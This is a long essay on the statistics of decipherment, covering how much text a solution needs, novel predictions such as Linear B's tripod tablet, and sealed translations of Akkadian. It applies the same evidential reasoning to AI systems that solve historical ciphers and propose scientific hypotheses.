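The amount of text needed grows quickly when signs can share values. If each of 400 signs can take any of 49 values, there are 49⁴⁰⁰ possible keys, and identifying one takes about 2,250 bits. If half of the 5.6 bits per sign is redundant, a solver needs a text about 800 signs long. The SIGIL texts ran to nearly 14,000 characters and still had several incompatible Sanskrit "readings", because matching dictionary words is a far weaker test than reading grammatical Sanskrit.

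Codebreakers meet the same kind of key in homophonic ciphers, in which several symbols can stand for one letter. The Zodiac killer, a serial murderer in California in the late 1960s, sent a newspaper a cipher of 340 characters with 63 different symbols. If any symbol can stand for any letter, the key has 296 bits and the unicity distance is 93 letters. Shapiro points out that this overestimates the number of keys, since it includes absurd ones in which dozens of symbols stand for Z. But the killer's poor spelling and grammar increase the length needed. According to Láng's *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology*, specialists rejected a solution that covered only the first half because the symbols had too few chances to recur in such a short text. They accepted a 2020 solution of the whole text by David Oranchak and his collaborators after others had tested it.

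### Optional vowels and loose spelling

Decipherers often allow a sign more than one reading, as many real scripts do. This reduces the redundancy because more strings of signs then count as sensible. If a reader can choose between two readings at every sign, the redundancy falls by up to one bit per sign, and with four readings it falls by up to two bits. The table shows the worst case for the 87-sign syllabary.

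| Readings allowed for each sign | Redundancy left (bits per sign) | Signs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 138 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 200 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 367 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 2,200 |
| 10 | none | no length is enough |

A decipherment needs more text to rule out other readings if the decipherer can choose which vowels to add. In English without vowels, *bt* could be *bat*, *bet*, *bit*, *but*, *beat*, *boat* or *about*. Choosing among seven words takes 2.8 bits, or 1.4 bits for each of the two signs.

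A choice that the solver makes once for the whole text allows far fewer alternative readings. In 2025, codebreakers working on a letter that the English diplomat William Perwich wrote in 1670 found eight Qs, far more than English should have. The National Archives' *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years* explains that six of them were towards the right-hand margin, which suggested that Perwich had filled up his lines with meaningless letters. Ignoring fillers at the ends of lines is one decision, supported by the position of the Qs, whereas a solver free to ignore any awkward letter would be making a new decision at every letter.

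Critics of Michael Ventris thought his Linear B spelling rules were too loose. In 1965 the classicist Douglas Young called them a parlour game that could turn English or Latin into plausible Greek. He told of an Oxford don who converted the names of the Fellows at dinner into Linear B syllables and read them all as Greek gods. In *Emmett L. Bennett, Jr., Michael G.F. Ventris, Alice E. Kober, Cryptanalysis, Decipherment*, Palaima (2017) considers the story apocryphal and points out that Young's own name, which becomes *do-u-ka-ra jo-u-ka*, yields no god. Palaima also notes that people on Cyprus wrote Greek for at least 500 years in a syllabary with similar ambiguities.

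Young was right that the rules weaken the evidence from any one word. But a dinner party supplies perhaps a dozen names, while by 1950 scholars had about 1,800 inscriptions from Knossos and 636 fuller tablets from Pylos. With that much text, Ventris's decipherment could withstand the loss of a good deal of redundancy.

### An unknown language

Not knowing which language a text is in isn't a much bigger problem than loose spelling, as long as the language is one that scholars already know well. There are about 7,000 languages today (Braović, Krstinić and colleagues, 2024, *A Systematic Review of Computational Approaches to Deciphering Bronze Age Aegean*), and choosing among them adds only 13 bits to the key. In the syllabary example, four more signs of text would cover that. Shannon dealt with an unknown type of cipher in the same way, by treating the choice of type as part of the key.

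This works only if each language comes with a fixed dictionary and grammar. If the language is lost, the solver has to supply the words too. Every meaning the solver assigns to a new word is another choice, and the solver can't check that choice if the word occurs only once. Shannon saw that his method needed some idea of which messages were likely. He wrote that for a message between "Martian invaders", the probabilities would be too uncertain to mean anything.

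Elizabeth Barber, an archaeologist and linguist, applied this kind of reasoning to ancient scripts in *Archaeological Decipherment* (1974). She argued that one can calculate how much text a provable decipherment needs for each type of script. In Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), she restated her conclusion about Linear A, the Cretan script from which Linear B developed. There is still too little text to prove a decipherment if the language is unrelated to any we know, and barely enough if it is related to one. Her conclusion applies equally to readings that people have since produced with AI.

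Barber makes an exception for languages built like the Semitic ones, for which she thinks there is too little text even though scholars know the family. Arabic *kataba*, "he wrote", and *kutiba*, "it was written", share the consonants *k-t-b*, and the vowels carry the grammar. Each Linear A sign stands for a consonant and a vowel, so a scribe would write *ka-ta-ba* and *ku-ti-ba*, which share only the last sign. A decipherer would find it hard to see that the two words are related.

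Linear A also shows why the number of possible keys can be a poor guide. Braović and colleagues class its signs as mostly known because of their relation to Linear B. If the values borrowed from Linear B are right, they remove most of the 440 bits of uncertainty about the key, but scholars still don't know the vocabulary, as with Etruscan.

### The Phaistos Disc

Barber's main example of a text that is too short is the Phaistos Disc. She counted 241 signs on it (Robinson gives 242), 45 of them distinct. She argued that there isn't enough evidence to prove or disprove any claimed decipherment of it.

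Length alone does not make the Disc impossible to decipher. Suppose its 45 signs belong to an 87-sign syllabary, each stands for a different syllable, and the language is well known and written with strict spelling. The key then has about 270 bits, and with 3.2 bits of redundancy per sign, 84 signs would be enough. The Disc has nearly three times as many. If each sign can have four readings, the requirement rises to 225 signs, and with five readings it rises to over 300, more than the Disc has.

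Most of those assumptions have no support. Alice Kober wrote in 1948 that the number of signs in the full script "cannot even be conjectured". Nobody knows the language, and there is no second text to test a key on. A determined solver can therefore produce a reading such as Barber's favourite, a double hymn to Zeus and the Minotaur, by picking a language, loosening the spelling until words appear, and explaining the remaining gaps as names or lost vocabulary.

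Letting each sign stand for a word makes the problem worse. Láng warns against reading a text as a series of nouns with no grammar because "it works too easily". Such a reading is nearly impossible to disprove, since another solver could turn the same signs into a list of demons or alchemical terms. Any string of nouns would count as sensible, so the redundancy is zero and more text would not help. Siva Raj's Indus key also assigns words to signs. The more words he would have accepted for each picture, the less the pictures limit his choices.

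Barber's claim that nobody can disprove a reading of a short text goes slightly too far. Critics can reject a reading if its author breaks their own key or relies on a word from the wrong century. But they can't use the Disc to choose between two readings that both follow their own rules and make sense.

### Messages hidden in Shakespeare

Since the nineteenth century, many people have claimed to find hidden messages in Shakespeare's works, often messages saying that Francis Bacon wrote the plays. William and Elizebeth Friedman, who had broken codes for the US government, examined these claims in *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined* (1958). They began by asking whether the message made sense and whether the method would lead anyone who applied it to that message and no other, rather than whether Bacon could have written the plays.

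The word *honorificabilitudinitatibus*, from *Love's Labour's Lost*, shows why they needed the second question. In 1910 Edwin Durning-Lawrence rearranged its 27 letters into the Latin *Hi ludi F. Baconis nati tuiti orbi*, "These plays, F. Bacon's offspring, are preserved for the world". The same letters also spell *Ubi Italicus ibi Danti honor fit*, "Where there is an Italian, Dante is honoured". They have about 10²² different arrangements and, as with Newbold's Latin, nothing in the method favours one over another.

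Similar claims still appear. In 2009 R. L. Winnick argued that the Sonnets conceal the name of the Earl of Southampton, Henry Wriothesley, because three lines contain all the letters of WRIOTHESLEY twice. Shapiro points out that the Sonnets have more than 2,100 lines, and that chance would produce about three such lines. Winnick had found such lines at about the same rate in other poets' sonnets.

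Shapiro wants anyone who makes such a claim to count every arbitrary choice behind it. Sometimes the count supports the claim, as with *Contramours*, a sixteenth-century French book published under a pseudonym. The first letters of the 14 lines in a prefatory poem spell THOMAS SEBILLET. Shapiro supposes that a searcher might have tried five poems and checked both the first and the last letters of the lines, which makes ten places to look, or 3.3 bits of choice. At 3.2 bits per letter, the name supplies about 45 bits, far more than the search used. If the searcher could instead have taken any of the first ten letters in each line, there would have been 10¹⁴ possible selections, or 46.5 bits, and the name would be worthless as evidence.

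### Two ciphers read with AI

In September 2026, AI engineer Carter Church announced that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had read a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's marshals. The model worked for six hours from one prompt and one image. Church told Live Science (*AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*) that there was "essentially zero chance an incorrect key could produce coherent and historically consistent output".

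The language of the letter is known, so Shannon's method applies. The cipher has 155 signs, according to Antipov (2026), in *Историки ждали больше двух веков. GPT-6 Astra за 6 часов расшифровала письмо*. If each sign could stand for any of 26 letters, the key has about 730 bits. French is about as redundant as English, so ruling out every other reading would take about 230 signs of text. If each sign could stand for any of 500 letters, syllables and words, it would take about 430, assuming the same redundancy per sign. Church published the transcription, the key and a program that reproduces the result (凤凰网, *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开*, 2026), so anyone can compare these figures with the letter's length.

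If the letter is comfortably longer than that, Church is right about keys that are wrong throughout. But a mostly correct key would also produce coherent French, perhaps with the wrong town or the wrong number of troops. Antipov reports that the model recovered most of the key, and Láng says that codebreakers often cannot identify one or two signs in codes of this kind.

*Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes two ciphers by the seventeenth-century Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart. The shorter has 64 numbers in two lines of 32, and follows 32 numbered paragraphs in one of his books. Claude's rule is to take the first number in a line, count that many words into the first paragraph, and write down that word's first letter, then do the same with the second number and the second paragraph, and so on. The result is a rhyming prayer for Charles II, whom Urquhart supported.

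At a generous estimate, Claude could have tried 1,000 books, with ten ways of dividing each into sections and ten ways of picking a letter. That makes 100,000 rules, or about 17 bits. Claude also chose this cipher from several unsolved problems, but even 50 candidates would add fewer than six bits. One number fits only if a Latin phrase counts as a single word, and allowing that adds a few more bits. The 64 letters supply about 205 bits, far more than all these choices combined.

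The longer cipher needed more adjustments. Its rule uses the pages of another book, and 231 of the 275 readable numbers lead exactly to the right word. The other 44 miss by one to three words, one page has to count twice, and nine letters make no sense. Specifying which 44 numbers to adjust, and by how much, takes about 285 bits. The 275 letters supply 880 bits, so most of the evidence remains. If every number had needed the same freedom, specifying the adjustments would have taken about 770 bits, leaving very little evidence.

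These sums are only as reliable as the letters Jaff reports. Commenters on *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) have questioned the solution, and one linked to a claimed refutation. Anyone with the right edition can check the short cipher by counting words.

### Counting the choices behind an AI answer

The same comparison applies to answers that don't involve ciphers. The alternative answers a system could have given, along with the adjustments it could have made to each, take the place of the keys, and the facts the answer has to fit take the place of the letters. A fact is worth one bit if a wrong answer would fit it by luck half the time, and about ten bits if a wrong answer would fit it one time in 1,000.

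An AI system might explain why a drug fails in some patients by pointing to a pair of genes. Choosing from 200 genes gives 19,900 possible pairs. If the system can also set the threshold for each gene at any of ten levels and define failure in any of five ways, there are about ten million possible explanations, or 23 bits. An explanation that correctly sorts 20 patients, half of whom the drug failed, fits about 20 bits of data, and about nine wrong explanations should do equally well. With 40 patients, the expected number of wrong explanations that fit falls to about 1/110,000.

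The count has to include explanations the system never tried but would have accepted. Shannon made the same point about codebreaking, where the "might have been" keys matter as much as the real one. A log of the system's attempts therefore gives only a minimum. The facts also have to be independent. Forty patients from one family, or ten papers that analyse the same data, provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

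Finding that few rival explanations fit the data rules out only rivals of the kind counted. If the drug fails because of something the patients eat, the best-fitting pair of genes is the wrong explanation, however few other pairs fit. A codebreaker who assumes the wrong type of cipher has the same problem, but will usually discover the mistake if the text is long, because no key of the wrong type will make sense of it.

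Rough numbers are often good enough. Underestimating the alternatives by a factor of 1,000 changes the result by only ten bits. One such error would not matter for Urquhart's short cipher, but two would ruin the case based on 40 patients. For many of the questions people most want AI to answer, though, even rough numbers are unavailable. If a system explains why the Indus cities declined, nobody can list the other explanations it might have given, or say how likely the evidence of drought would be if its explanation were false. Counting can still expose a bad answer to such a question, for example when the explanation has more adjustable parts than there are facts to fit, but an answer that passes does so only on the basis of guessed numbers.

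## When does a successful prediction count as proof?

Rival explanations are hard to count because nobody else can see most of a solver's choices. A text dug up after a decipherer has settled on a key avoids this problem, because the decipherer cannot have adjusted the key to fit it. A consequence of a claim is called a novel prediction if the claim's author fixed it before seeing the evidence and did not use it to build the claim.

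Judges seldom know how far an author adjusted a key to fit the old texts, but they know the author did not adjust it to fit a text found later. A fit with a new text is therefore more convincing, even though in principle a key fits a text equally well whether the text was found before or after the key was proposed.

### From word endings to Greek

The best-known case is Linear B. In the 1940s Alice Kober found families of words that began alike and ended differently. Scholars number the signs, so a reader can see one family much as she did, without sounds:

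- 08-73-30-12
- 08-73-30-41-36
- 08-73-30-41-57

Judson, in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, explains what Kober inferred from such families. The two longer words have sign 41 where the short one has sign 12. Most signs stood for a consonant plus a vowel, so if the unchanging part of the word ended in a consonant, 12 and 41 should share that consonant and have different vowels. In another family, signs 05 and 37 alternate in the same way, so they should share some other consonant, while 05 should have the same vowel as 12, and 37 the same vowel as 41.

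| | Vowel 1 | Vowel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consonant 1 | 05 | 37 |
| Consonant 2 | 12 | 41 |

Kober arranged ten signs in a grid like this. Michael Ventris extended it using the Pylos tablets that Emmett Bennett published in 1951. According to Nash's *Cracking the Code of Linear B*, he had placed 48 signs by February 1952, seven of them wrongly. The grid restricted the sounds Ventris could assign, because once he gave one sign a sound, every other sign in its row had to have the same consonant and every other sign in its column the same vowel.

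On 1 June 1952 Ventris tried out some sounds in Work Note 20, one of a series of papers he posted to other scholars. John Chadwick, a Cambridge classicist who began working with him that summer, goes through the steps in *The Decipherment of Linear B* (1958). Sign 08 begins so many words that it was probably a plain vowel, and Ventris took it to be *a*. Signs 06 and 37 look like *na* and *ti* in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read. This gave the consonant *n* to the row of 06 in his grid and the vowel *i* to the column of 37. Sign 30 sits where that row and column cross, so it had to be *ni*.

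Ventris then looked for Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos, which a scribe with no signs for single consonants might write *a-mi-ni-so*. Only one suitable word on the tablets, 08-73-30-12, had the right signs in the right places. The grid already had 73 in the *i* column, as *mi* requires. With 12 as *so*, another common word, 70-52-12, became *?o-no-so*, which is Knossos if 70 is *ko*. The longer forms of Amnisos came out as *a-mi-ni-si-jo* and *a-mi-ni-si-ja*, which is how Greek adjectives meaning "of Amnisos" would look if scribes left off a final *s*. The words for "boy", "girl" and "total", whose meanings scholars had worked out from the layout of the lists, also began to look Greek.

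Ventris had expected the language of Linear B to be related to Etruscan, and he warned his readers that the idea that it was Greek would probably "dissipate itself in absurdities". He was bothered by the sign for "and", which would not give the Greek word *te*. The sign turned out to be *qe*. Ventris did not know that linguists comparing Greek with related languages had long ago worked out that early Greek must have had such a sound. They had in effect made a prediction about Linear B before anybody could read it. But they were wrong about the word for "on account of", which they had expected to contain a *w* in early Greek. The tablets spell it *e-ne-ka*, without one.

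### The tripod tablet

In the summer of 1952, Ventris's decipherment still rested on tablets he had already studied. A critic could fairly ask which words he had used to fix the signs' sound values, and which others had then read as Greek. Carl Blegen's excavation at Pylos had just produced about 400 more tablets, many of them illegible under a crust of lime. Nash quotes Ventris telling Chadwick that if the Greek words were real, there should be "pretty clear confirmation" of them in the new material. Ventris sent Blegen his list of values. In November he and Chadwick submitted an article that gave values for 65 signs, and museum staff in Athens cleaned the tablets over the winter.

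Blegen started on the cleaned tablets in the spring of 1953. One of them, now called PY Ta 641, has drawings of pots beside the words. Blegen replaced the signs with Ventris's sound values and got the following.

| Word | Greek meaning | Drawing and number |
|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de* | two tripods | three-legged pot, 2 |
| *ti-ri-po* | tripod | three-legged pot, 1 |
| *qe-to-ro-we* | four-eared | pot with four handles, 1 |
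| *ti-ri-jo-we* | three-eared | pot with three handles, 1 |
| *a-no-we* | earless | pot without handles, 1 |

Greeks called the handles of a pot its ears. The pots these adjectives describe are all called *di-pa*, which resembles Homer's *depas*, a cup or larger vessel. "Is coincidence excluded?" Blegen asked Ventris in a letter that May.

For these few words, the drawings are as good as a bilingual text, because anyone can count legs and handles without knowing the decipherment. Blegen also read the text himself before Ventris had seen it.

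Other parts of the tablet fitted less well. At first nobody could find a Greek word for *qe-to*, the name of another kind of jar, though Bennett later suggested an early form of *pithos*. *Di-pa* has an *i* where Homer has an *e*. One adjective has the ending used for two pots but appears beside the number 1, which Chadwick attributed to a scribe's mistake. The phrases describing the tripods could be translated in several ways, and there was no good way to choose between them. Chadwick's explanations are reasonable, but he found them after seeing the text, so they don't count as successful predictions. The words that match the drawings use only 13 different signs, so they directly tested only 13 of the 65 values. Judson reports that nearly a sixth of the signs in the script still have no agreed sound.

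Chadwick got another chance to test the key in 1955, when he found a fragment in the Heraklion museum showing half of a horse's head. It fitted a broken tablet on display that listed horses and foals, and supplied the missing first words of the two lines, *i-qo* and *o-no*, which are close to the Greek for horse and ass. The match shook the museum's director, Nicolas Platon, who had been sceptical. It is weaker evidence than the tripods, since both words are short and the drawings hardly distinguish asses from horses.

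### Had Ventris seen the tablet first?

The match on PY Ta 641 was so good that some critics suspected a trick. If Ventris had seen the tablet before June 1952, he could have taken his sound values from it, and the match would not be evidence that they were right. Arthur Beattie, professor of Greek at Edinburgh, never accepted the decipherment. *The Ventris–Chadwick Correspondence and the Decipherment of Linear B* (Thompson 2019) lists a 1959 newspaper article by Beattie whose title draws a comparison with the Piltdown hoax, the forged fossil skull.

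Blegen (1959), in *A necessary corrective to Beattie's article in MIO VI, 33-104*, replied by citing the excavation record. Ventris had dated Work Note 20 to 1 June 1952, before the excavators found the tablet in two pieces on 4 and 10 June. Nobody could have read the pieces until conservators removed the lime from them.

The date of the Work Note is not enough to settle the matter, because the note did not contain all the values that Blegen used. Ventris had not yet worked out *qe*, the first sign of the word for "four-handled", and was still reading it as *pe* in a letter of 18 June. By then both pieces had been excavated. For that sign, the relevant dates are November, when the article with its *q* series went to the journal, and the following spring, when Blegen first looked at the cleaned tablet.

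According to Chadwick, some critics then suggested that Ventris had obtained a different tablet with similar contents, used it and destroyed it. No record could rule that out, because the tablet's destruction would explain the lack of evidence. But the suggestion requires both an unknown tablet and a fraud, while people other than Ventris held the excavation record and the posted notes.

### Working out the odds

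Chadwick called the odds against an accidental match astronomical. Those odds depend on how easily a wrong key could have produced words that suit the drawings. Five words can serve as a test: *ti-ri-po-de*, *di-pa*, *qe-to-ro-we*, *ti-ri-jo-we* and *a-no-we*. I leave out the singular *ti-ri-po* because it adds very little once the form for two has matched. If a wrong key has a one-in-20 chance with each word, and the words are independent, its chance of matching all five is (1/20)⁵, or one in 3.2 million. If loose spelling raises the chance to one in three per word, the chance of matching all five is (1/3)⁵, or one in 243.

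But the words are not independent. *Ti-ri-jo-we* begins like *ti-ri-po-de* and ends like *qe-to-ro-we*, so a wrong key that happened to match those two would already match most of it. *A-no-we* has the same ending. Suppose this raises the chance of matching each of the last two words from one in 20 to one in four. The chance of matching all five is then one in 128,000. On the looser assumption, where the chance for each of the last two rises from one in three to two in three, the chance of matching all five is about one in 61.

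A less obvious kind of dependence also arises because a reader who is too generous with one word will probably be too generous with all of them. Someone who thinks one in 20 and one in three are equally likely to be the right figure should average the two results, one in 3.2 million and one in 243. The average is about one in 486, because nearly all the risk comes from the one-in-three case.

The drawings are a good reason to prefer the stricter figures. Critics complained that a single sign could stand for up to 70 syllables, which would seem to give a three-sign word 70³, or 343,000, readings. Chadwick answered that many of these combinations rule each other out. Also, although a string of signs can have many Greek readings, a Greek word has only one or a few spellings. When a drawing has already fixed the meaning, a wrong key has to produce one of those spellings by chance. With 87 signs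 there are about 57 million strings of four. Even if a lenient reader would accept 1,000 of them as labels for a drawing of a four-handled pot, a random string would be one of them only once in 57,000 tries. That figure is too favourable to Ventris, since some signs are much more common than others and a key fitted to Greek will tend to produce Greek-looking strings. A two-sign word like *di-pa* is also far easier to match by chance.

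How much the match should change anyone's mind depends on how plausible the key was beforehand. Many people had announced solutions to Linear B, so suppose a sceptic gave Ventris's key a one-in-100 chance of being correct, and thought a correct key would match all five words 80 percent of the time. If a wrong key had a one-in-128,000 chance of matching them all, the sceptic should now put the odds at about 1,000 to one in favour of Ventris. If that chance was one in 61, the sceptic should give the decipherment only about one chance in three of being right.

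These calculations assume that Blegen tried only one key. If 100 people had sent him wrong keys, each with a one-in-61 chance of matching, he could have expected one or two matches.

### An Egyptian decree and a Carian bilingual

Scholars could test Champollion's key in a similar way after his death. In 1866 Karl Richard Lepsius found a stone at Tanis, in the Nile delta, with a decree that Egyptian priests had issued at Canopus in 238 BC. The decree is in hieroglyphs, in demotic (a cursive Egyptian script) and in Greek. Its hieroglyphic text is almost complete, while the Rosetta Stone's is badly broken. Scholars could translate the hieroglyphs with the existing key and then compare the result with the Greek. The two versions agreed, including on an order to add an extra day to the calendar every four years, a detail that a wrong key would be unlikely to produce by accident.

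Lepsius had spent years improving Champollion's system, so he was not a neutral judge, but anyone who knew Greek could check his reading against the Greek text. A more serious limitation is that the decree shares stock phrases with the Rosetta Stone, which scholars had already used to work out the hieroglyphs, so the passages with new content are better evidence.

A new text allowed scholars to decide between two sets of sound values for the letters of Carian, a language of south-west Anatolia. Many of the letters look Greek, and for a long time scholars gave them Greek sounds, with poor results. From the early 1980s the Egyptologist John Ray used short inscriptions from Egypt, with names in both Egyptian and Carian, to argue for very different sounds. Ignacio-Javier Adiego and Diether Schürr revised his values. In 1996 excavators at Kaunos found an inscription in Carian and Greek that honours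 two Athenians, one of them called Lysikles, son of Lysikrates. Only the new values gave forms of both names in the expected places, though scholars had to adjust a few letters for the local alphabet.

The bilingual confirmed the sounds of the letters. It did much less for the meaning of Carian words, most of which remain obscure.

### The Isthmian dispute

New texts do not always settle an argument. In 1986 a stone slab with a long inscription in a script called Isthmian, or epi-Olmec, turned up at La Mojarra, in the Mexican state of Veracruz. John Justeson and Terrence Kaufman announced in *A decipherment of epi-Olmec hieroglyphic writing* (1993) that they could read part of it. They proposed that its language was an early ancestor of the Zoquean languages of southern Mexico. There is no independent record of that language, so they reconstructed it from its modern descendants and took further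 clues from the region's customs and other scripts.

Kaufman and Justeson then looked for texts that had played no part in the decipherment. In *An independent test of Epi-Olmec decipherment* (1994), they examined a mask and a piece of pottery. In 1997 they reported on a column of signs that earlier scholars had overlooked on the side of the La Mojarra stone. They said the values they had assigned to the signs produced a text that made sense and followed the grammar they had already worked out.

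Stephen Houston and Michael Coe, two specialists in Maya writing, got the opposite result when they applied the proposed values to the inscription on a stone mask in a private collection. The reading they got was nonsense. Rice (2004) reported in *BYU archaeologist helps disprove scholars deciphering claims* that Houston called the 1993 results "flimsy and unconvincing".

So the same key passed when its inventors judged it and failed when its critics did. Differences between the two texts may partly explain this. According to Mesoweb, the inscription on the mask has about 101 signs, of which 25 were new to the script, so the 1993 key could not have had values for those. A text with that many gaps can look like nonsense even if the other values are right. The column comes from the same monument as most of the evidence for the key. It probably deals with the same events in the same vocabulary,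 so a key fitted to the rest of the stone would have an advantage there whether or not it was correct.

Justeson and Kaufman supplied both the sign values and the reconstructed vocabulary used to read the texts. Ventris could not change the Greek word for tripod, but a linguist who reconstructs a lost language has some latitude over what its words were and meant. The readings are also hard to check against drawings. Houston told BYU News in *Mesoamerican relic provides new clues mysterious ancient writing system* that Isthmian texts are so long that it is hard to link the signs to any picture. Only five to ten examples of the script are known, so few further tests are possible.

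Vonk (2020), in *Yet Another “Decipherment” of the Isthmian Writing System*, doubts that the material can support a unique solution and offers a quick test of whether a script can have one.

The judges on each side knew what they hoped to find, so a blind trial would have made both sides' results more informative. Somebody could transcribe the mask once with the proposed key and 19 times with keys whose values had been shuffled, then give all 20 versions to a specialist in Zoquean languages who did not know which was which. If the proposed key was worthless, the specialist would have a one-in-20 chance of picking the version that used it.

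### Hypotheses from AI systems

A prediction deserves most weight when its author fixed it beforehand, a wrong theory would probably have missed it, and someone else judged the result. The tripod tablet was a strong test on all three criteria, but the Isthmian column was strong only on the first. The same criteria apply equally to AI systems that propose scientific hypotheses, where the counterpart of a tablet under lime is an experiment whose result does not appear in anything the system was trained on or given.

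In February 2025 Google described its AI co-scientist, in which AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain stretches of DNA get into many different species of bacteria, which his group had worked out but not yet published. The DNA spreads with the help of tails taken from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, but a phage's tail normally fits only certain bacteria. The group had found that the DNA can use tails from different phages. Within two days the co-scientist had produced several explanations and ranked this one first.

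The full answer was not on the internet, but much of it had been published. The title of a 2023 paper from the same group states that this kind of DNA steals phage tails to spread, and New Scientist reported that the co-scientist had been given that paper. The system still had to predict that the tails came from more than one kind of phage. Penadés said that all the pieces had been published and that the system had put them together.

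A system can legitimately use background knowledge, just as Ventris needed some Greek to recognise tripods, but that knowledge affects how surprising a match is. If half of the specialists who read the same material would have suggested the same explanation, the match can at most double the odds that the system has an ability they lack. Giving the question to such specialists, and to the system without the 2023 paper, would show how much the paper helped.

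Gary Peltz at Stanford used the co-scientist to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It suggested three kinds of drug, and Peltz picked two other targets. In tests on human liver tissue grown in the laboratory, two of the three AI suggestions worked and neither of Peltz's did. Because the failures were reported too, a reader can work out how likely this result was by chance. If two of the five candidates were going to work and the system had chosen its three at random, it would have included both 30 percent of the time. One of the successful suggestions was also an old idea, since a 2015 paper had already proposed BRD4, the protein the drug blocks, as a target for treating liver fibrosis. An experiment of this kind tests whether a drug works, not whether the system's explanation of why it works is right.

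Selection is harder to judge when a system considers thousands of possibilities. In October 2025 Google and Yale University reported that C2S-Scale, a model trained on data from individual cells, had simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs. It predicted that one of them, silmitasertib, would make certain cells more visible to the immune system, but only in the presence of a little interferon, a signalling protein. Laboratory tests confirmed this in a type of cell absent from the model's training data. A prediction that a drug will work under one condition and fail under another is harder to get right by luck than a prediction that it will work. But its value as evidence about the model depends on how many of the other predictions anyone tested, and how those turned out. If a laboratory tests 100 worthless hypotheses and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing to succeed, about five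 will.

Some newer studies avoid the problem of leaks by producing their own data. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, by designing experiments for an automated laboratory, had cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40 percent. The laboratory tried more than 36,000 mixtures over several rounds. The model could not have read the results in advance, and the number of attempts is public. However, the model learned from each round before proposing the next, so the final mixture is weak evidence of how good its first guesses were. The best of thousands of results also tends to look better than it is, because measurement errors inflate some of them by chance. Measuring the winning mixture again corrects for that.

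### Sealed answers

Researchers can also design a test to greatly reduce the risk of leaked answers and unreported failures. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians did this with First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own research. They had not published their proofs, and they posted them in encrypted form about a week before releasing the key. According to most of the experts who assessed its answers, Google DeepMind's system Aletheia solved six of the ten, though the experts disagreed about one of the six. Everybody knew there were ten questions, so they could see the four failures as well as the successes.

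The same method also works for a prediction whose answer nobody has yet. A laboratory can publish a digital fingerprint of an AI system's prediction, a short code computed from the text that reveals nothing about it. When the experiment is over, the laboratory releases the text and anyone can confirm that it produces the same code. This proves that the prediction existed when the fingerprint was published, but not that it was the only one. A laboratory could publish fingerprints of two predictions, one that a drug will work and one that it will fail, and release only the one that turns out to be right. To prevent this, somebody outside the laboratory has to keep a list of every fingerprint, and the laboratory has to release the text behind each one.

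## When does agreement between solvers count as evidence?

Sealed answers can also show that several solvers reached the same result without copying one another. In 1857 the Royal Asiatic Society in London used sealed translations to test the decipherment of Akkadian, the language of ancient Assyria and Babylonia. The strength of this evidence depended on what the translators already had in common, and the same is true when several AI systems agree.

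### Four translations under seal

Henry Rawlinson, a British diplomat, and Edward Hincks, an Irish clergyman, had done most of the work on Akkadian, and many people did not believe their results. William Henry Fox Talbot, an inventor of photography who had taken up cuneiform, wrote in 1855 that people doubted the foundations of the system as well as the details. One sign could stand for several syllables, and sceptics thought this gave readers far too much freedom. In an essay that Day translated as *Brandis on the Assyrian Inscriptions and the Mode of Interpreting Them*, Brandis, a scholar at Bonn, gave the reasons for German distrust of many of Rawlinson's and Hincks's translations.

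In March 1857 Talbot sent the Society a sealed translation of an inscription of Tiglath-Pileser I, who ruled Assyria from about 1114 to 1076 BC. Rawlinson was planning to publish his own translation of the same text. Talbot argued that if other scholars endorsed Rawlinson's version after it appeared, doubters would attribute their agreement to his authority, but they couldn't say that about a translation finished beforehand. The British Library has a draft that Talbot made six weeks before he proposed comparing the translations. The inscription suited the comparison because it changes subject abruptly and contains many names and specific facts.

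The Society asked Rawlinson, Hincks and Jules Oppert, a German-French scholar, for sealed translations too, and printed all four in *Comparative Translations*. Rawlinson and Talbot covered the whole text, though Talbot skipped passages he found obscure. Hincks had time for 28 of the 54 paragraphs. Oppert translated 21, working from a poorer copy and into English, which was not his native language. The Dean of St Paul's, the historian George Grote and the Egyptologist John Gardner Wilkinson opened the packets. They only had to compare English texts, so they did not need to read cuneiform. The four accounts of the king's first campaign are typical.

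| Translator | Enemy army | Enemy kings | What the number 50 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawlinson | 20,000 Muskayans | 5 | years they had held two countries |
| Talbot | 20,000 men of the city of Sirki | 5 | years they had taken the tribute |
| Hincks | 20,000 Muskians | 5 | years they had occupied the land |
| Oppert | 20,000 men of the Moschi | 5 | tribes they ruled |

The translations agreed on numbers almost everywhere. Horace Hayman Wilson, the Society's president, compared the versions separately and found that no more than three names really differed in a list of 39 countries. Only one of the paragraphs that both Rawlinson and Talbot had translated struck him as quite different. The translators disagreed more over individual words. Rawlinson described three hundred fugitives as heretics, while Hincks described them as female slaves. In a hunting scene, Rawlinson wrote that the king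 killed ten wild buffaloes and captured four, while Hincks wrote that he killed four elephants and captured four. Modern translations have ten elephants killed and four captured, so Rawlinson had the right number killed and Hincks had the right animal.

The translators had already marked as doubtful many of the passages where their versions differed most. This counts in their favour, because people inventing a translation would have had no reason to be unsure in the places where others would disagree with them.

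### What the seals could not prevent

The seals stopped the translators from copying each other's translations, but all four already used many of the same sign values. *The Earliest Contributions to the Decipherment of Sumerian and Akkadian* (Cathcart, 2011) describes how much Rawlinson and Hincks had learned from each other. In 1846 Hincks worked out which signs on clay tablets matched the more elaborate signs on a long stone inscription. Rawlinson wrote that this work had helped him more than his own copies of the three-language inscription on the cliff at Behistun, in Iran.

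Hincks and Rawlinson had sometimes worked more independently. In June 1846 Hincks told an audience in Dublin that the Old Persian script was partly syllabic. Rawlinson announced the same discovery from Baghdad in August, and learned only months later that Hincks had made it first. Their agreement on that point is better evidence than anything in the sealed packets, though both had built on earlier work by the German scholar Georg Friedrich Grotefend.

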